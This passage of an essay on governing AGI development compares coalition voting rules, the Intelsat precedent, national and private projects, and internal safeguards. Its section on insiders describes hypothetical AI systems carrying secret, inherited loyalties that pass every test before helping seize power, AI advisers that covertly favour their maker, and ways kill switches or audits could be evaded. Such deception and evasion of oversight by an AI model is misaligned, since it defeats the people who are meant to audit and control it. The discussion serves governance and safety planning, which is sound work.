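If an intelligence explosion followed, the board could soon have a decisive strategic advantage. MacAskill and Hadshar suggest that the board might automate almost the whole economy, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building superintelligence. It could also give power back, for example by publishing the model's weights, but only if it chose to. They admit that these examples are speculative.

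How far this could go depends on how fast AI improves, how long the fast improvement lasts, and how much the project needs from outsiders. Suppose two projects follow the same path but one starts six months later. The leader is about 1.4 times as capable as its rival if capability doubles every year, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. But if the monthly doubling stops after three months, the leader is never more than 8 times as capable, and the rival catches up six months after the leader levels off. A project that still needed Dutch machines and Taiwanese chips would also have to bargain with the Netherlands and Taiwan.

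*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that a leader could turn a short lead into a lasting one by filing patents on an unprecedented scale or shaping regulations in its own favour. Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration* (2025) lists several developments that would spread power out: the intelligence explosion might never happen or might fizzle, competitors might catch up, and commercial competition might give the public access to very capable models. MacAskill and Hadshar claim only that nobody can rule out an explosion that is fast, long and concentrated in one project. That possibility is reason enough to plan for a world government without predicting one.

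MacAskill and Hadshar think a private company is the least likely to become a world government, because its own government has far more force and can take it over. Nothing within a country could take over a national project in this way, but other countries could threaten war or withhold chip-making equipment until they got access. A coalition of governments would face the fewest outside checks, because it would have more military power, could include the whole chip supply chain, and would leave fewer adversaries outside. MacAskill and Hadshar still prefer a coalition because its members could restrain each other, so their case depends on how well those restraints would work.

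### Votes in a project led by two powers

Voting rules are the most obvious restraint. Suppose two great powers each hold 40% of the votes in a joint project and ten smaller states each hold 2%.

| Votes needed | Can the two powers decide without the others? | Can one power act without the other? |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Yes | Only if all ten smaller states join it |
| 70% | Yes | No, since it can reach only 60% |
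| 85% | No, they need three smaller states | No |

With a 70% voting threshold, the smaller states' votes can never change a result, so the two powers could settle everything in private and treat the formal meeting as a ceremony. At 60%, the smaller states matter only when the powers disagree and all ten vote together, so the opposing power can block a proposal by winning over just one of them. At 85%, any eight smaller states can block a decision. But the two powers need only three of them to pass it, and would naturally start with those that depend on them most.

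A higher threshold also makes deadlock more likely. Suppose the ten smaller states vote as a bloc, and the two powers and the bloc each independently approve 80% of proposals. About 90% of proposals would pass at the 60% threshold, 64% at 70% and 51% at 85%. If all twelve members voted independently and each had a veto, only 7% would pass. If the members could not agree, the project might fail to fix a dangerous flaw or lose its lead to an outsider.

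A deadlock among members pauses training if the project needs their vote to continue. If training instead continues until they vote to stop it, either power can block a pause. To make pausing easier, a charter could require 85% of the votes to start a larger training run but only 20% to stop one. Either power, or the ten smaller states together, could then call a halt. But a power with a secret national project could halt the joint one to give its own time to catch up.

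### A coalition on the model of Intelsat

Allies have already used weighted voting to run an important technology. In 1964 the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat to build a global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes the voting rules. Votes depended on expected use of the network, which gave the United States 60.1% at first, and the American share was guaranteed never to fall below 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5%, so at least some Europeans had to agree.

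For some of these decisions, including budgets and contracts, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly that much, so the Europeans could delay a decision but not block it permanently. In practice, members took most decisions unanimously.

The network reached every inhabited continent by 1969. The United States kept its promise to renegotiate the terms, and from 1973 new rules capped its share of the votes at 40%.

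The Intelsat precedent is encouraging, but American negotiators had expected their technological lead to shrink anyway. A country whose lead in AI was growing would have less reason to give up votes, as Forethought acknowledges. Intelsat's members also couldn't use a telephone satellite to overpower one another. The Soviet Union stayed out and set up a small rival network that posed no threat to anyone. A great power left out of an AGI project would have much stronger reasons to race or attack than the Soviet Union did.

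Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) applies the model to AI. The project's nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other eight would share 15%. Another 10% would go to countries that agreed not to train the most advanced models themselves, and the project would sell the remaining 23% in stages. Companies could buy equity but not vote.

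Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as setting the AI's basic rules or releasing its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of at least six founders.

The draft treaty in the proposal's appendix leaves out that second condition, which could determine who controls the project. If unsold equity carried no votes, then before the first outside sale the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or 67.5% of the vote, even if the countries that received the 10% could vote. It could then make every major decision alone, and the other members would in effect be only investors.

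A host government could also ignore the votes and seize the data centres on its territory. Forethought's proposal would put half of them in the United States, give the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches, and encrypt the model's weights so that six founders would have to cooperate to unlock them. These are serious protections, but the encryption protects a stored model better than one in use, because chips have to decrypt a model to run it.

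The kill switches raise a similar problem. If any founder could use them alone, a small founder such as New Zealand could shut down the whole project. Nick Bostrom suggests that several countries regularly send signed messages to the data centres, which would keep running only while enough messages arrived. If nine countries sent messages and six were needed, any four countries could stop the project. The host might still try to disconnect the shutdown device once its engineers were alone in the building.

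The draft treaty has no clause on leaving. If four founders left and kept their parts of the key, the other five could not unlock the weights. If departing founders had to give up their parts first, they would lose their main protection against the members that stayed. Taking a copy of the model would protect them better, but it could restart the race. The founders would need to agree on terms for leaving before the project produced anything valuable.

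China would not be a founder, because Forethought assumes that the United States would refuse to include it, but it could join later. The plan leaves Taiwan out of the founding group partly to make it easier for China to join. Countries that kept training the most advanced models without permission would lose all AI-related trade with the members. If China joined to escape that penalty, its agreement would be coerced in the sense used here. Forethought accepts that leaving China out could lead to racing or conflict, so this design does more to manage relations among American allies than to end the rivalry with China.

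### Insiders and loyal AI systems

Even if governments shared votes fairly, a few people inside the project could take control of it. Large undertakings have usually needed many willing people, which limits what a small group can do. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak, according to Rose Hadshar, and even dictators need soldiers and officials who will carry out their orders. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this limit.

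One danger is AI that openly obeys a single leader. During a crisis, a government might replace soldiers with robots that follow both the law and the head of state, without deciding which takes priority when the two conflict. The robots might then obey an illegal order that human soldiers would have refused.

AI could also be secretly loyal to someone. Suppose the head of a project has replaced most of its researchers with obedient AI systems. The head tells these systems to give the next generation a secret loyalty to the head, and each generation then does the same to its successor. Eventually an army buys robots that run on a later generation. The robots pass every test and behave normally until the head orders them to seize the capital.

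A small group might not need either kind of loyalty if it alone could use the best AI for hacking, strategy and weapons design. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) imagines an executive and a few trusted researchers who have unrestricted access to their company's next model and gradually use it to gain power. They could hack into military robots or secretly build their own, so they would not need the many conspirators that a traditional coup requires.

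Historical evidence partly supports these fears. Davidson and colleagues count more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, some of which needed only a few battalions. Mature democracies have almost never had one, partly because soldiers expect each other to refuse. Researchers have also trained models that hide their aims until a chosen moment. But in April 2025, Davidson and colleagues thought that giving a prominent AI system a secret loyalty would be very difficult, because it took a lot of technical work and the deception was easy to discover. The danger grows if AI takes over that work while auditors fall behind.

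A single project is harder to audit because nobody outside it has equally good AI to check its systems. If several armed forces bought all their AI from that project, one hidden loyalty in its systems could also affect them all. Davidson and colleagues therefore advise governments not to centralise AI development unless they must to reduce other risks.

Members of a joint project have reasons to inspect each other's work, which is an advantage over a national project. Suppose that five members each send auditors who have a 40% chance of finding a hidden loyalty in the project's AI. If the teams work independently, the chance that at least one finds it is 92%. If they all use the same tools, it could be as low as 40%. If they rely on an AI system that shares the hidden loyalty, they may find nothing. But each member also brings staff who might plant a loyalty to their own government.

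Davidson and colleagues recommend dividing the development work between teams and having several people review all the code. They also recommend taking a digital fingerprint of each model just after training and storing copies in several places, so that later tampering can be detected. In a joint project, each member could keep a copy of the fingerprint and use its own auditing tools. Armed forces could buy AI from several independent developers, but not if a joint project had a monopoly.

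Companies could gain influence less visibly. In a fictional scenario by Hadshar, the US government merges all American AI development under a council. The leading company wins three of the nine seats and also supplies the council's security systems and AI advisers. The advisers subtly favour the company, and the other members' models are too weak to detect it. The scenario is not evidence that this will happen, but it illustrates a problem that voting rules would not prevent, because members who all get their advice from one contractor may vote freely and still decide what the contractor wants. Forethought's coalition would also contract out its AI development, so its members would need advice from someone other than the contractor.

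### Five designs compared

| Design | Who holds the weights | Who votes | Who can leave | What could stop misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat-style coalition | The project, with the founders sharing the keys | Member countries, in proportion to equity | Draft treaty has no exit clause | Two-thirds votes, shared keys and kill switches |
| UN-led project | An international agency | All states, or the Security Council | Depends on the treaty | Votes and vetoes, which could also block urgent action |
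| One national project | One government and its contractors | That country's officials | Staff can resign, but foreign states have no membership to give up | Courts, legislators and foreign threats |
| Regulated private development | Several companies | Directors and shareholders | Investors can sell, and companies can move | Regulators, courts and competitors |
| Open global investment | One or more companies | Shareholders around the world | Investors can sell | The host country's laws, and assets and switches held abroad |

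A UN-led project would have the broadest claim to represent humanity. The international authority in the Baruch Plan was an early version. MacAskill and Hadshar doubt that the United States would give up so much power, and think pressing for a UN-led project could lead it to go ahead alone. They also see problems with the two simplest voting rules. With one vote per country, about 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. If votes were given to individuals instead, a country might use AGI to create huge numbers of digital citizens and outvote everyone else. Fixed voting shares avoid both problems but could become very unfair as populations change.

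A national project would be faster and easier to keep secure, because fewer governments would take part. But people in other countries would have no vote in its decisions. If the project's leader escaped the control of courts and legislators, no foreign partner could block the system's use or shut it down.

Regulated private development keeps several independent projects going, so they can audit one another and customers can change supplier. But competition also pushes each company to spend less time on safety. MacAskill and Hadshar expect that a government would take over a company on the verge of AGI, probably in a hurry and without foreign partners. If they are right, private development could still become a national project, and at a dangerous time.

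Bostrom's open global investment model (2025) is meant to give foreigners a stake without a new international body. One or more companies would build AGI under government regulation, and people, companies and governments around the world would buy shares. Ideally even rival powers could invest, perhaps up to 20% for each country. The companies would keep some data centres abroad, and the host government would promise not to nationalise them. The model relies on existing property law, so it could start quickly. Influential shareholders in many countries would have a reason to oppose a seizure.

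Bostrom points out that a purely American project would give all ownership to 4.2% of the world's people. On the Gini index, where 0 is perfect equality and 1 means that one person owns everything, that distribution scores about 0.96. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for the ownership of shares worldwide. By this measure his model is less unequal than a national project, but still extremely unequal. Voting power could be even more unequal, since in one of his examples a founder's share carries 1,000 votes and an ordinary share carries one.

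The model's main weakness is that it depends on the host government respecting property rights when it would have the most to gain by seizing the property. An investor can sell shares more easily than a state can leave a treaty, but selling would not protect the investor from a company or government that already dominates the world.

### Safeguards inside the project

Under any of these designs, someone inside the project has to notice danger and be able to stop the work. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, proposes seven safeguards for a project run by the US government:

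- regular reports on dangerous capabilities, with protection for staff who dissent
- pauses that any member of the technical staff can start, and that need senior approval to last longer
- a civilian board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress
- an audit team, and a separate team that estimates the risk
- a division that follows rivals' progress and plans for crises
- a project to develop ways of verifying international agreements
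- a plan that limits how much work and authority AI researchers may take over from people

The board would have the strongest powers. Developers would have to show the board evidence that a model was safe before training it, after its main training, before using it inside the project and before giving it access to more systems. A supermajority would have to approve each step. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks nobody can yet provide convincing evidence of safety for models much more advanced than today's, so she expects the rule to cause long pauses. She would also limit how much AI could speed up research, since a 30-fold speedup might require at least 30 times as much human oversight.

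These safeguards are mainly meant to prevent accidents. She leaves the concentration of power outside the scope of her paper, and her board would judge whether a model was safe, not whether its owners were using it fairly. An obedient model could pass every check and then help its owners seize power. But she does want the crisis division to plan for a coup inside the project, which might require an emergency shutdown or military intervention. In a joint project, members would first have to agree on whose army would intervene.

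Her security advice also conflicts with Forethought's. She would cut the data centres off from outside networks to prevent theft, but foreign leaders could then not use Forethought's kill switches to shut them down remotely. Members could instead station their own officers next to the power supply, though a host that meant to seize the project could arrest them.

### Is a world government worse than a race?

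Some critics think a world government would be worse than the dangers it was meant to prevent. In his 2008 essay *The Totalitarian Threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan argued that totalitarian regimes had weakened when new leaders lost faith in the system, partly because freer countries were visibly doing better. A world government would have no freer countries to be compared with. Caplan guessed that there was a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would arise in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand. He lowered this to 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not fall, and raised it to 25% if only one remained.

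In a June 2025 interview with the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat, the investor Peter Thiel suggested that a tyrant could get people to accept a totalitarian world state by talking constantly about catastrophe and promising safety. Thiel, a Christian, calls this figure the Antichrist. He thinks people who warn about new technology should also count such a state among the dangers. Douthat replied that such a ruler might use the surveillance technology that Thiel invests in.

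Caplan compares one world government with a world of many independent countries, and Thiel compares world government with the technological dangers its supporters want to prevent. MacAskill and Hadshar instead compare a coalition with a single government or company that wins the race and answers to nobody. If an intelligence explosion would let any winner dominate, Caplan's world of many independent countries may not survive the race. A verified halt might preserve it, but would bring the surveillance already described.

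A rough calculation shows where they disagree. Suppose an uncontrolled race has a 20% chance of letting one winner dominate the world, and a joint project has a 60% chance because it faces fewer outside checks. If a lone winner of the race would become a lasting tyranny half the time, the race carries a 10% risk of tyranny. If the joint project's internal checks cut that 50% chance to 10%, its overall risk is 6%, which makes it safer than the race. If they cut it only to 20%, its overall risk is 12%. If we instead use Caplan's 25% for any world government, however it arose, the risk is about 15% for the joint project and 5% for the race.

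The reply to Caplan and Thiel is therefore strong only if the members of a joint project can restrain each other. MacAskill and Hadshar also argue that going from one ruler to a government that represents 100 million people matters far more than going from that government to one that represents the whole world. The first step increases the number of people represented 100-million-fold, and the second only 80-fold. But counting the people represented greatly overstates the power of those whose governments can always be outvoted.

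Forethought's draft treaty would also make the arrangement temporary, requiring members to agree on permanent terms within five years of building AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. This would give them time to learn, perhaps with AGI's help, before settling how to govern the world. But the smaller members could insist on better terms only if they still had something the largest member needed, such as chips, keys to the weights or control of some of the data centres.
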